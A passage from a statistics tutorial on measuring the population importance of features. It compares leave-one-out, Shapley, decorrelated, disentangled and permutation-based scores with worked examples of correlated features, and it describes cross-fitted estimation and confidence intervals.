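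We can split the 0.79 into 0.04 that only X₁ provides, 0.04 that only X₂ provides, and 0.71 that either can provide. The 0.71 counts towards the population importance of the pair but not towards that of either feature alone.

By the earlier formula for linear models, withholding either feature increases the expected squared error by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between them. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) also shows this for two normal features. The R-squared values therefore depend on ρ as follows.

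| Correlation | Importance of each feature | R-squared of each feature alone | Importance of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

### The dispute over low scores

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this shrinkage "correlation distortion". They accept that the low score is correct about prediction, since a model without X₁ does almost as well, but they worry that users will take it to mean that the outcome hardly depends on X₁. In the example, Y rises by one unit for each unit of X₁ when X₂ stays the same. Adding an independent feature X₃ with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.5 would give X₃ an importance of 0.05, ranking it above both X₁ and X₂.

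They propose that an importance measure should not depend on how a feature is correlated with the others, and that in a linear model it should equal the feature's squared coefficient. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the first requirement suits only some purposes. They require only that every measure give a feature a score of zero exactly when the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome given the other features.

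We want this discount when deciding which features to collect. If X₁ and X₂ are two blood tests, whichever a hospital buys first raises R-squared from 0 to 0.75, and the other raises it by another 0.04. A score that ignored the correlation would overrate the second test, because the hospital already has most of its information from the first.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, describe the two sides as sensitivity and necessity. Predictions can be very sensitive to a feature they do not need, because another feature could take its place. In linear regression, coefficients measure sensitivity and t-statistics are closer to necessity, and few statisticians would call one a distorted version of the other. The practical danger Verdinelli and Wasserman describe remains, because a bar chart of single-feature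 scores does not show the 0.71.

### Grouping correlated features

The simplest remedy is to treat X₁ and X₂ as one group and report the group's importance, 0.79. Population importance still means the loss from withholding features, and grouping also helps with estimation. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) points out that when many features are highly correlated, their individual importances nearly vanish and tests become unreliable. Grouping the features, by clustering or from prior knowledge, recovers some of the power to detect them.

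However, a group's score does not distinguish between its members. A pair in which only one feature was useful could also score 0.79. The analyst also has to decide where to divide the groups, and correlation cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.9 can produce different groups from the same data.

*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) builds a tree of feature groups instead of using a single grouping of the features. Agglomerative clustering starts with single features and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The method then examines groups along the tree and passes their importance down to their members, so that importance does not disappear when the members are highly correlated.

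Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest growing a group around one feature of interest. We start with X₁ alone, add the feature most correlated with the group, recalculate the group's importance, and repeat until the group contains every feature. The importance can only rise as the group grows, and in the example it goes from 0.04 to 0.79 when X₂ joins. Adding an important independent feature would also raise it, so to check for overlap we compare the jump with the new feature's own importance. The jump of 0.75 is what X₂ predicts when X₁ is unavailable, and X₂'s own importance of 0.04 is what it adds when X₁ is available. The difference, 0.71, is information that X₁ could have provided instead.

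### Scoring against a small baseline

Another option is to add the feature to a small baseline set instead of removing it from the full set. With an empty baseline, X₁ and X₂ each score 0.75. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, call this "keep-one-in", as opposed to "leave-one-out". (They study which characteristics predict how much a treatment helps a patient, but the comparison works in the same way.)

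The result is useful for choosing a single feature, but the scores can't be added up, since 0.75 + 0.75 exceeds the total of 0.79. It also gives credit to a proxy. If the outcome is instead Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ has no effect of its own, but it still has an R-squared of 0.81/2, or about 0.41, compared with 0.50 for X₁, because it predicts X₁ well. An empty baseline also misses any feature that predicts only in combination with others.

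### Shapley population importance

Removing a feature from everything and adding it to nothing are the two extremes. Williamson and Feng average over these and all the cases in between. Let v(A) be the best achievable predictiveness with only the features in set A. With p features in total, the Shapley population importance of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|A|! (p − |A| − 1)! / p!] × [v(A ∪ {j}) − v(A)]

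where the sum runs over every set A that does not contain j, including the empty set, and |A| is the number of features in A. The second bracket is the gain from adding j to A. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in A come before j.

Two features can be added in two orders. Adding X₁ first raises predictiveness by 0.752, and adding it second raises it by 0.040, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.396. X₂ has the same value, and the two sum to the total of 0.79. Each value is the 0.04 unique to that feature plus half of the 0.71 they share.

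The values add up to the difference between the best predictiveness with all features and with none. They are never negative, and two identical features get the same value. Williamson and Feng conclude that these properties "clearly address the issue of correlated features".

The difficulty is computation. With p features there are 2ᵖ sets, and each needs its own model. Twenty features require about a million models, whereas population importance for each of the 20 features requires 21. Williamson and Feng reduce the number by using another characterisation of the Shapley values, as the scores that come closest to satisfying

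v(A) ≈ v(∅) + the sum of φⱼ over the features in A

in a weighted least-squares regression over all the sets. They run this regression on a random sample of sets, and require the approximation to hold exactly for the empty set and the full set. They prove that the number of sampled sets only has to grow in proportion to the number of cases n for the estimates to converge at the best possible rate. The sampling favours very small and very large sets, so it often draws the same set again and the number of different models is much smaller than the number of draws. For 5,000 patients, however, this can still mean training hundreds or thousands of models. The confidence intervals also have to allow for the sets that the sample left out, as well as for the limited number of patients.

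### What Shapley values add

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that Shapley values are far more complicated than LOCO, take far more computation, and add little. They question why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in every possible submodel, when most of these predict badly and nobody would use them. They also see no reason why importances should add up, particularly when features interact. And they find Shapley values hard to interpret. LOCO is the increase in error when we drop a feature, but a Shapley value of 7.2 has no comparable meaning. The example supports this last objection, since a hospital that buys the two tests gains 0.75 from the first and 0.04 from the second, not 0.40 from each.

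The main argument is that Shapley values do not remove the effect of correlation. The example is a linear model with d features, where X₁ has variance 1 and coefficient β, and every other feature has coefficient γ.

- If the features are independent, LOCO and Shapley values agree. Both give X₁ a score of β² when γ = 0, and zero when β = 0.
- If all the features are copies of each other and only X₁ has a coefficient, LOCO is zero and the Shapley value is β²/d, which approaches zero as the number of copies grows.
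- If all the features are copies and X₁ is the only one without a coefficient, LOCO is again zero, but the Shapley value of X₁ can be large. It is γ²(d − 1)²/d. (The paper prints γ²d², which is more than the whole predictable variance.)

The last two cases are weaker evidence than they seem. If X₁ and X₂ are copies, then Y = X₁ + noise and Y = X₂ + noise describe the same population, so any measure that depends only on the population must give X₁ the same importance in both. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, likewise note that one cannot tell from the data which copies have the coefficients. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, consider the function 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is always 10⁶ times x₂. The first input has by far the larger coefficient and variance, but they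 find it reasonable to give both inputs the same importance because the function can be calculated from either alone.

Near-copies are a more serious problem, because the data do determine their coefficients. Owen and Prieur show that if a function equals x₁, and x₂ is a normal variable with correlation ρ to it, x₂ receives a share of ρ²/2. At a correlation of 0.9, x₂ gets about 40% of the credit, although it adds nothing once x₁ is known. This violates Reyero Lobo and colleagues' condition, which they warn can lead to false discoveries. Cho and Joseph give a similar example with the function x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ and x₂ is independent of both. The Shapley share of x₃ is 0.20.

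Cho and Joseph prefer proportional marginal effects, which also add up to the total but weight some orders more than others. With only two features, the method divides the total in proportion to their population importances. A pure proxy therefore gets nothing, and the share of x₃ in their example falls from 0.20 to 0.0000005. The method still requires every subset of the features, so Cho and Joseph apply it only after selecting the features that appear to matter. When two features are near-copies, their shares depend on the ratio of two very small importances, which is hard to estimate well.

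Shapley values can also detect features that both the keep-one-in and leave-one-out scores miss, which the linear examples do not show. Suppose we add a third feature X₃, a copy of X₁, to the earlier example in which Y is 1 exactly when two fair coins, X₁ and X₂, differ. The keep-one-in score of X₁ is zero because X₁ predicts nothing by itself, and its leave-one-out score is zero because X₃ replaces it. Its Shapley value under R-squared is 1/6, because in one of the six possible orders X₁ comes after X₂ but before X₃, and it then raises R-squared from 0 to 1. X₃ also gets 1/6, and X₂ gets 2/3. Morzywołek and colleagues list this kind of situation, in which a feature predicts only in combination with some of the others, as one that only the Shapley value detects. Shapley values are therefore useful when screening for features that might be involved in the outcome at all, but a positive value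 does not prove that a feature adds something to the rest.

Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that a score of β²/d for a copy is some improvement on zero. With two or three correlated features, the improvement is large, as the scores of 0.40 and 0.04 show. With 50 near-copies, each would get at most 2% of the credit, and grouping them would work better.

### Decorrelated importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman also define a measure that meets their own requirements. They imagine a population in which X₁ is independent of the other features, but X₁ and the others have the same distributions as before and the outcome depends on them in the same way. Decorrelated importance is the loss in squared error from withholding X₁ in this population, divided by the variance of X₁. In the example, each feature's decorrelated importance is 1, its squared coefficient, whatever the correlation.

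One problem is that the imaginary population contains combinations of features that hardly ever occur in reality. X₁ and X₂ differ by more than 2 in about 16% of its cases, but in fewer than one in 100,000 of the real ones. To estimate the importance, a learner must predict the outcome for combinations almost absent from its training data. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, another feature was almost determined by the square of the feature of interest, and the estimated decorrelated importance came out far too low. Errors in the fitted model also do more damage to decorrelated importance than to LOCO, because they affect its estimate in direct proportion, while LOCO depends on their squares, which are much smaller when the model is good. The correction for this bias works worst when the correlation is strong, which is when someone would want to use the measure.

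They therefore settle on a compromise, normalised LOCO, which divides the usual loss by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the example this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, which is again the squared coefficient, and the calculation uses only combinations of feature values that occur. If the features were exact copies, the ratio would be 0/0 and therefore undefined.

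Outside linear models, normalised LOCO still depends on the correlation. If the outcome is X₁² plus noise, the normalised score of X₁ is 2(1 + ρ²), which rises from 2 when the features are independent to 3.6 when their correlation is 0.9. Both measures also depend on the feature's units, since recording height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its squared coefficient by 10,000. Standardising the features before comparing them removes the dependence on units. Even then, the scores describe how the outcome responds to a feature, not how much predictiveness we would lose without it.

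### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du and colleagues change the features instead of the population. Their measure, Disentangled Feature Importance, is meant for interpretation, not feature selection. For instance, genes in the same biological pathway are often active together, and a biologist may want to see all the genes that reflect the pathway, not only those that add information the others lack.

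The method first transforms the features X into mutually independent hidden components Z. It then calculates the importance of each component, which is straightforward because independent components share no information. Finally, it passes these scores back to the features, giving each feature a component's score multiplied by the square of how strongly the feature responds to that component, averaged over the population.

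For standardised normal features, the components can come from a symmetric linear transformation. In the example,

X₁ = 0.85Z₁ + 0.53Z₂ and X₂ = 0.53Z₁ + 0.85Z₂

so Y = 1.38Z₁ + 1.38Z₂ + noise, and each component has a score of 1.38² = 1.9. X₁ receives (0.85² + 0.53²) × 1.9 = 1.9, and so does X₂. As a share of the variance of Y, this is 0.40 each, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods in fact agree for any linear outcome with two standardised normal features, whatever the coefficients. Disentangled importance therefore treats proxies in the same way. The next table compares the example with the outcome that depends on X₁ alone, again with a correlation of 0.9 and a noise variance of 1.

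| Share of the variance of Y | X₁ and X₂ when Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise | X₁ when Y = X₁ + noise | X₂ when Y = X₁ + noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population importance | 0.04 each | 0.095 | 0 |
| Added to no features | 0.75 each | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 each | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 0.40 each | 0.50 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.40 each | 0.30 | 0.20 |

In linear models with standardised normal features and this transformation, disentangled scores add up to the total, and Du and colleagues show that they reproduce Genizi's 1993 decomposition of R-squared. In other cases, the scores may not add up to the total. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are both copies of one variable U with variance 1, and Y is still their sum plus noise. Du and colleagues take U itself as the first component and an unrelated random variable as the second. The first component then scores (1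 + 1)² = 4, which is the whole predictable variance, and the second scores zero. Each copy responds fully to U, so each receives 4. On the R-squared scale, each copy scores 0.80 and the sum is 1.60, although R-squared with both features is only 0.80. Du and colleagues intend this result, which they interpret as showing that both features carry the same signal, not that a prediction needs both.

However, the result depends on the choice of components. If U is normal, we could also write it as (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal components. The symmetric transformation approaches this form as the correlation rises to 1. Each component then has a score of 2, and each copy receives half of each component's score, so the copies score 2 each instead of 4, even though the population is the same. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they have defined a family of measures.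 To choose one, an analyst has to decide how to measure the distance between features and components, how the components are distributed, and how much to smooth the transformation. They recommend reporting the amount of smoothing and checking how sensitive the results are to it.

Du and colleagues' example of a feature and its square shows that a feature can have a high disentangled score without helping prediction. Let X₂ be a standard normal variable U, and let X₁ be its square, standardised to have a variance of 1. With U as the first component, their formula gives X₁ twice the score of X₂, even if the outcome is U plus noise. In that case the square does not help to predict the average outcome, alone or together with X₂, so its population importance and its Shapley value are both zero under squared error. It gets the higher disentangled score only because it responds strongly to changes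 in U. A high disentangled score is therefore a reason to examine how a feature relates to the others, but it does not justify paying to collect the feature.

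## How population importance relates to importance in a fitted model

Most importance scores in machine-learning software describe a trained model f. The software removes a feature's information by shuffling its values, redrawing them given the other features, or training a new model without the feature, and then measures how much the expected loss rises. These methods can give very different results, even when f is the best possible prediction function.

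In the earlier example, the outcome is Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where both features are normal with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose a model has learned the conditional mean exactly, so f(x) = x₁ + x₂.

| What the analyst does with X₁ | Rise in expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Shuffle it across cases | 2 |
| Redraw it given X₂ | 0.38 |
| Leave it out and retrain | 0.19 |

If the retrained model is also the best possible one, the 0.19 is the population importance of X₁ under squared error, before we divide by the variance of Y.

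### Permuting a feature

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, needs only one trained model. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each case gets some other case's value, and records how much the average loss rises. Burk and colleagues write the population version as

E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

where L is the loss and X̃ⱼ has the same distribution as Xⱼ but is independent of the outcome and the other features. Fisher and colleagues' model reliance is the ratio of the same two losses.

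Permutation importance describes the fitted model f. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that for a linear regression the permutation importance of Xⱼ is 2βⱼ²Var(Xⱼ), whatever the correlation between the features. The factor of 2 appears because permuting replaces each value with an independent draw, and the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. Bladen and colleagues note that dropping the feature from the model's formula without retraining gives half this value.

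Shuffling also produces combinations of features that never occur. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a data set records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of retired children in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. In our example, shuffling X₁ creates the same unrealistic pairs of values as the imaginary population used to define decorrelated importance. The training data contain almost no information about such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how the algorithm extrapolates.

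Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the effect with two features that had a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome equal to X₁ plus a little noise. They trained random forests on 200 cases. Shuffling X₂ increased the error even though X₂ had no effect on the outcome. A shuffled case with a small X₁ and a large X₂ lies in a region without training data. Many trees predict its outcome by averaging training cases in which both features are large, so the prediction is far too high. When neural networks were trained on the same kind of data, their predictions in these empty regions differed widely from one network to another.

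In a larger simulation with ten features and 2,000 cases, the forests and networks both ranked two correlated features above three independent ones with the same coefficient, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear. The scores for the forests and networks accurately describe how those models behave on shuffled cases, but they are of little use to someone who will apply the models only to real cases.

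A useless feature can have a large permutation importance even in a model that predicts as well as possible. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which X₂ is a copy of X₁, the outcome is standard normal and independent of both, and the model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂. On real data the model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction and has an expected squared error of 1. Shuffling X₁ raises the error to 3.

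Borgonovo and colleagues equate the permutation importance of a perfect predictor, under squared error, with twice Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated importance. This is true when the feature's effect adds to those of the others, as in our example, but not in general. If the conditional mean is X₁X₂ and the correlation is still 0.9, shuffling X₁ raises the squared error by 3.62, while twice the decorrelated importance is 2. They differ because shuffling compares predictions from shuffled values of X₁ with outcomes from the real population, whereas decorrelated importance is computed entirely in the imaginary population, where X₁ and X₂ are independent.

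### Redrawing a feature given the others

Conditional permutation avoids impossible combinations by drawing a feature's new value from its distribution among cases with the same values for the other features. In the pregnancy column, for example, a man would always stay "not pregnant". Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed a version for random forests in 2008.

If f is the conditional mean μ, this method gives exactly twice the population importance under squared error. Write X̃ for the case with the redrawn values. The outcome's noise is unrelated to the redrawing, so it contributes the same amount to both errors, and the rise is

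E[(μ(X̃) − μ(X))²] = 2 E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ₛ)]

The equality holds because, given the remaining features, μ(X̃) and μ(X) are independent draws from the same distribution. The expected squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Du and colleagues prove the result this way. Half of the right side is the population importance from the earlier formula. In the example, X₁ has a variance of 0.19 given X₂, so redrawing it raises the expected squared error by 0.38.

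The match is specific to squared error, and Du and colleagues warn that it can fail under other losses. For the two independent coins, redrawing X₁ lowers the accuracy of the best classifier from 0.80 to 0.50. Half of that drop is 0.15, but the population importance of X₁ under accuracy is 0.20. With X₁ redrawn, the classifier does worse than the best classifier that uses only X₂.

For a trained model that isn't the conditional mean, half the rise in squared error works out to

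E[Cov(μ(X), f(X) | X₋ₛ)]

This is the average covariance between the true conditional mean and the model's prediction as the feature varies and the others stay fixed. The score therefore counts the model's response to a feature only as far as it matches the real one. If the model's response has the right shape but is 10% too weak, the score is 10% too low. Retraining would give a value only 1% too low, provided the new model reached its optimum, because the 10% error is squared. Random errors in f that are unrelated to μ don't change the conditional score, but under retraining they lower the importance by their full variance. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) find more generally that the model's error enters the conditional score linearly and the retraining score quadratically.

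In practice, the conditional distribution is hard to estimate. Burk and colleagues' software offers several methods, including a normal approximation, which is fast but limited to continuous features, and random forests, which can also handle categories. Another common method predicts the feature from the others and shuffles the prediction errors. Du and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the errors are independent of the other features. It can also produce values outside the feature's range, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert every feature to a normal scale, shuffle the errors there, and convert back. They prove that the new cases then have the right distribution if the features' dependence is like that of a multivariate normal. A simpler method is to group cases that are similar on the other features and shuffle only within each group. But with many other features, the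 groups have to be wide to contain enough data, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that the shuffling may then force extrapolation again.

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, instead replace the feature with a "knockoff", an artificial feature that has the same relationship to the other features as the original but adds no information about the outcome once the real features are known. They compare the model's loss on real and knockoff data case by case and test the difference, which avoids retraining the model for every feature. Their score is better suited to testing whether a feature matters than to measuring how much it matters, because a knockoff may still be correlated with the original feature given the others. Even an exact copy of the feature would meet the definition of a knockoff,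 and it would give a score of zero. Half the score therefore need not equal the population importance, even for a perfect model.

### Retraining without the feature

LOCO, as described earlier, compares the model with a second one trained without the feature:

E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Instead of deleting the column before retraining, some researchers shuffle it, which keeps the number of features the same. With enough data, the new model learns to ignore the shuffled column, so the result is nearly the same as deleting it. Either way, the original and retrained models make predictions only for real combinations of features.

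LOCO looks most like the definition of population importance, but it compares the functions a learner found, not the best possible ones. Burk and colleagues explain that such a comparison can describe one particular model, a learning algorithm averaged over possible training sets of a given size, or the population. Only the population value is independent of the algorithm and the amount of training data.

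LOCO for 60 features requires training 61 models, and if the analyst sets aside data to score them, less is left for training. Minipatch LOCO, which Gan, Zheng and Allen proposed in 2022, avoids both problems. It trains hundreds of small models, each on a minipatch, which is a random subset of the cases and of the features. To predict case i with all the features, it averages the models that did not train on case i. To predict without feature j, it averages only the models that used neither case i nor feature j. The importance of feature j is the average difference in loss between these two predictions, and computing it requires no further training.

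The minipatch method's "full" prediction includes models fitted without feature j. If each minipatch contains 80% of the features, these are a fifth of the models in the average. Suppose the models with the feature average to μ and those without it average to μ₋ⱼ. The full prediction then differs from μ by a fifth of the gap between them, and the importance comes out 4% too low.

Overlapping groups cause a larger distortion. In Zhao and Williamson's simulation with 800 features, three groups shared predictive features, and the minipatch method gave all three the same importance, 0.080. Retraining without one group at a time gave about 0.053. The minipatch method excludes every model that used any feature of the withheld group, which here means every model that used any of the three groups, because they overlap. The 0.080 therefore measures the loss from withholding all the predictive features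 rather than one group.

Small minipatches also predict badly when few features matter. If each contains 10 of 500 features and only five are informative, about 90% of the models have no informative feature. Cheng and Zheng (2026), in *LOCO-AdaMP*, therefore repeat the training and choose features with higher scores more often in each round. This improved predictions substantially in their simulations, most of all with 500 features. But it also changes what the scores mean, because a feature with a low score appears in fewer minipatches in the next round and its score then tends to stay low. Cheng and Zheng state that their intervals describe the trained ensemble, not the population. They also keep the sampling probabilities fixed when they withhold a feature. Rerunning the whole procedure without the feature would let other features replace it and would measure something different.

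### The gap between the retrained models and the population

Zhao and Williamson give an exact formula for how far the importance from two trained models is from the population importance. Let f be the trained model with all the features and f₋ₛ the one without group s. Applying the earlier split of the expected squared error to both models and subtracting gives

Importance from the trained models − ψₛ = E[(f₋ₛ − μ₋ₛ)²] − E[(f − μ)²]

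Here ψₛ is the population importance in units of squared error. The first term on the right is the reduced model's squared distance from its optimum, and the second is the full model's. The formula holds for any two functions, whichever algorithm produced them. Paillard and colleagues derive the corresponding result for other losses, replacing each squared distance with the model's excess loss over the best possible function.

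Linear regression failed in the earlier examples because the full and reduced models fell short of their optimums by different amounts. For the blood marker, the flat line without the marker was already optimal, while the full model was 0.01 from its optimum. Subtracting the full model's shortfall from the reduced model's gives 0 − 0.01, which cancels the true importance of 0.01, so the fitted importance was zero. For the feature that was the square of another, the full linear model was perfect and the reduced one was 0.089 from its optimum, so a feature with zero population importance received 0.089.

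Two bad models can also give the correct importance, so a correct importance is not evidence that the model is good. Let Y = X₁ + X₃² + noise, where the features and the noise are independent and standard normal. A linear regression misses X₃² with or without X₁, so both models have a squared distance of 2 from the best predictor for their features, and the errors cancel. The regression therefore gives X₁ its correct importance of 1, although it explains only 25% of the variance when 75% is possible.

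Importance estimates also depend on how well the reduced models are fitted. If an analyst tunes the full model carefully but trains the reduced models with default settings, the reduced models will be further from their optima and every feature will look more important than it is. Error in the full model shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking of features. Only differences between the reduced models' errors can change the ranking.

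With more data, both distances usually shrink. Zhao and Williamson prove that minipatch LOCO and the usual estimator of population importance agree in large samples if both models approach their optima faster than n^(−1/4) and some technical conditions hold. The squared distances then shrink faster than 1/√n, the rate at which sampling noise shrinks.

Paillard and colleagues doubt that flexible learners meet this condition. The general guarantees for neural networks and random forests get much weaker as the number of features grows, although these learners may do better when the outcome depends on a few underlying quantities. If the condition fails, most of the error in the estimated importance comes from the models' errors rather than from the limited number of test cases.

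Their remedy is to average the predictions of many models and calculate importance from the average, instead of averaging the importances of the individual models. Averaging predictions cancels some of the models' errors, while averaging importances only makes the score less noisy. In an analysis of body mass index and blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a combination of ten models had an R-squared of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.54 for the individual models. Two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass were more clearly important in the combined model, while their average scores across the individual models were hard to distinguish from zero. But averaging only removes errors that differ between models, so the average of ten linear regressions would still miss the blood marker.

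### A simulation with a known answer

Zhao and Williamson tested both approaches on data with a known population importance. They simulated 200 data sets, each with 1,000 cases and 60 independent standard normal features, of which only X₁ and X₂ affected a yes/no outcome. The paper gives the probability of "yes" as exp(2X₁ − 2X₂), which can exceed 1. They must have used the logistic function of 2X₁ − 2X₂ instead, since they call logistic regression correctly specified and this function reproduces their population importance for X₁, 0.0710.

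For each learner, they also calculated a fitted-model target, the importance of X₁ to that learner's models on a large independent test sample. The minipatch method used 500 minipatches, each with 80% of the cases and 80% of the features. The population method used Williamson and colleagues' estimator with sample splitting. Both methods produced 95% confidence intervals.

| Method and learner | Fitted-model target | Average estimate | Intervals containing 0.0710 | Intervals containing the fitted-model target |
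|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minipatch, logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0692 | 92% | 91.5% |
| Minipatch, linear model | 0.0571 | 0.0588 | 58.5% | 86.5% |
| Minipatch, strong random forest | 0.0690 | 0.0540 | 8% | 11% |
| Minipatch, middle random forest | 0.0672 | 0.0496 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Minipatch, weak random forest | 0.0612 | 0.0363 | 0% | 0% |
| Population method, logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0720 | 88% | 87.5% |
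| Population method, linear model | 0.0571 | 0.0619 | 90% | 91% |
| Population method, random forest | 0.0690 | 0.0592 | 57.5% | 68.5% |

With logistic regression, the fitted-model target almost equals the population importance, and both methods estimate it well, but their 95% intervals contain it somewhat less than 95% of the time.

The linear model's target is 0.0139 below the population value. By the formula for the gap, the full linear model must fall short of its optimum by 0.0139 more than the reduced model does. The minipatch estimates are close to this lower target, and their intervals often miss the population value.

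With a linear model, the population method's intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, but mainly because they are about three times as wide as the minipatch intervals. The method's average estimate is also too low, and its intervals contain the wrong target, 0.0571, just as often as the true value. With much more data, they would narrow around the wrong value.

Both methods perform worst with random forests. The strong forest's average minipatch estimate is 0.017 below the population importance, more than four times its average standard error of 0.0039. An interval based on that standard error accounts for the limited number of cases but not for the forest's failure to find the best prediction function. The intervals also miss the forests' own targets, though Zhao and Williamson caution that each learner's target is a single fixed value, while the models differ between data sets.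 The population method does better with a forest, but its intervals still miss the true value in 42.5% of the data sets.

This is only one simulation, with an outcome that suits logistic regression perfectly. Still, it shows that a flexible learner can give a poor estimate with 1,000 cases and 58 irrelevant features. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the relationship should try several learners, or a combination of them, and compare how well the full and reduced models predict on new data.

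### Choosing a measure for the question

Population importance is the natural measure for a hospital deciding whether to collect a feature, such as the blood test. Permutation importance would be badly misleading here. In the example with two correlated features, it would put the loss from giving up X₁ at 2, but a retrained model loses only 0.19. If the hospital has few patients and is committed to one learning algorithm, LOCO with that algorithm and sample size is the better guide to what it will gain from the feature this year. Population importance then indicates what it could gain with more data or a better learner.

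The answer changes if the laboratory stops reporting X₁ one night and nobody can retrain the model. The loss then depends on what the software enters for the missing value. Entering the average, 0, raises the expected squared error by 1, while entering the best guess from X₂, 0.9X₂, raises it by 0.19. The hospital can simulate such a failure by scoring past cases with the replacement value.

When the goal is to learn about the world, the trained model is only a tool, and its quirks are a source of error. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease, who may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease at all, whether a particular one is necessary for the best prediction, or whether a chosen set of others could replace it. Population importance answers the second question. For the first, the doctor needs to compare predictions from the biomarker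 alone with predictions that use no biomarkers. For the third, the doctor needs to test whether adding the biomarker to the chosen set improves prediction. Permutation importance does not reliably answer any of these questions, because it can be large for a feature with no information about the outcome.

An auditor who wants to know whether a deployed model uses a feature has to examine that model. Population importance cannot rule out that the model uses the feature, because its definition does not involve the deployed model. For a given population, the feature's importance is the same whether the deployed model ignores the feature or relies on it alone.

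In the earlier lender example, ethnicity has zero population importance once the neighbourhood is known. The default rate is 10% in the north and 30% in the south, where 90% of one ethnic group and 10% of the other live. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the lender bought a model trained on data without addresses. The model predicts 28% for everyone in the first group and 12% for everyone in the second, so its predictions depend entirely on ethnicity. Redrawing ethnicity given the neighbourhood leaves the expected squared error unchanged, so conditional permutation would not detect this dependence either. Plain permutation does, because it raises the error by 0.0128.

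Plain permutation can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose another model predicts the correct rate for each neighbourhood, then adds 5 percentage points for one ethnic group and subtracts 5 for the other. Every prediction is then wrong by 5 points. Shuffling ethnicity turns some overestimates into underestimates and vice versa, but the errors stay the same size, so the permutation importance is exactly zero. Retraining without ethnicity would improve the predictions, so ethnicity would have a negative importance. This happens because all these measures are based on the loss, and a model can use a feature without predicting better.

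The auditor should therefore change only each applicant's recorded ethnicity, run the model again and compare the predictions, which would differ by 10 percentage points for every applicant. This check detects direct use of ethnicity, but it would miss a model that reaches the same result through a proxy such as neighbourhood.

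## Estimating the importance and testing whether it is zero

To estimate population importance, we approximate two prediction functions, the best one that uses all the features and the best one that ignores group s. Williamson and colleagues train a model for each, compare how well the two models predict new cases, and derive a confidence interval for the difference in predictiveness. The usual interval is not valid when the true importance is zero, so a test for zero importance needs an extra step.

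### The procedure

We first divide the cases at random into K parts, or folds. Five is a common choice.

1. Set one fold aside. On the other folds, train a full model with all the features and a reduced model without group s.
2. Score both models on the fold that was set aside, and subtract the reduced model's score from the full model's.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds set aside in turn.
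4. Average the K differences.

This is cross-fitting. If fₖ and fₖ,₋ₛ are the models trained without fold k, and Pₖ stands for the cases in fold k, the estimate is

ψ̂ₛ = (1/K) Σ [V(fₖ, Pₖ) − V(fₖ,₋ₛ, Pₖ)]

Under accuracy, for example, V(fₖ, Pₖ) is the share of cases in fold k that fₖ classifies correctly.

Any learning algorithm can be used to fit the models, but a flexible one is less likely to make a systematic error like the linear regression's failure to use the blood marker. Williamson and colleagues mostly use the Super Learner, which trains several algorithms and combines their predictions, giving more weight to algorithms that predict well in cross-validation. Their R package, vimp, carries out the whole procedure, including the intervals and tests, and they also provide a Python version.

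### Why small errors in the models matter little

A trained model f̂ always differs somewhat from the best function f₀. To see how much this matters, we can split the error in its estimated predictiveness into three parts. With Pₙ for the cases used in scoring,

V(f̂, Pₙ) − V(f₀, P) = [V(f₀, Pₙ) − V(f₀, P)] + [V(f̂, P) − V(f₀, P)] + r

The first bracket is sampling noise. It would remain even if we knew f₀, because we score on n cases instead of the whole population. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is approximately normal in large samples, which makes a confidence interval possible. The second bracket is how far the trained model falls short of the best function. The remainder r is the difference between the sampling noise in the trained model's score and that in the best function's score.

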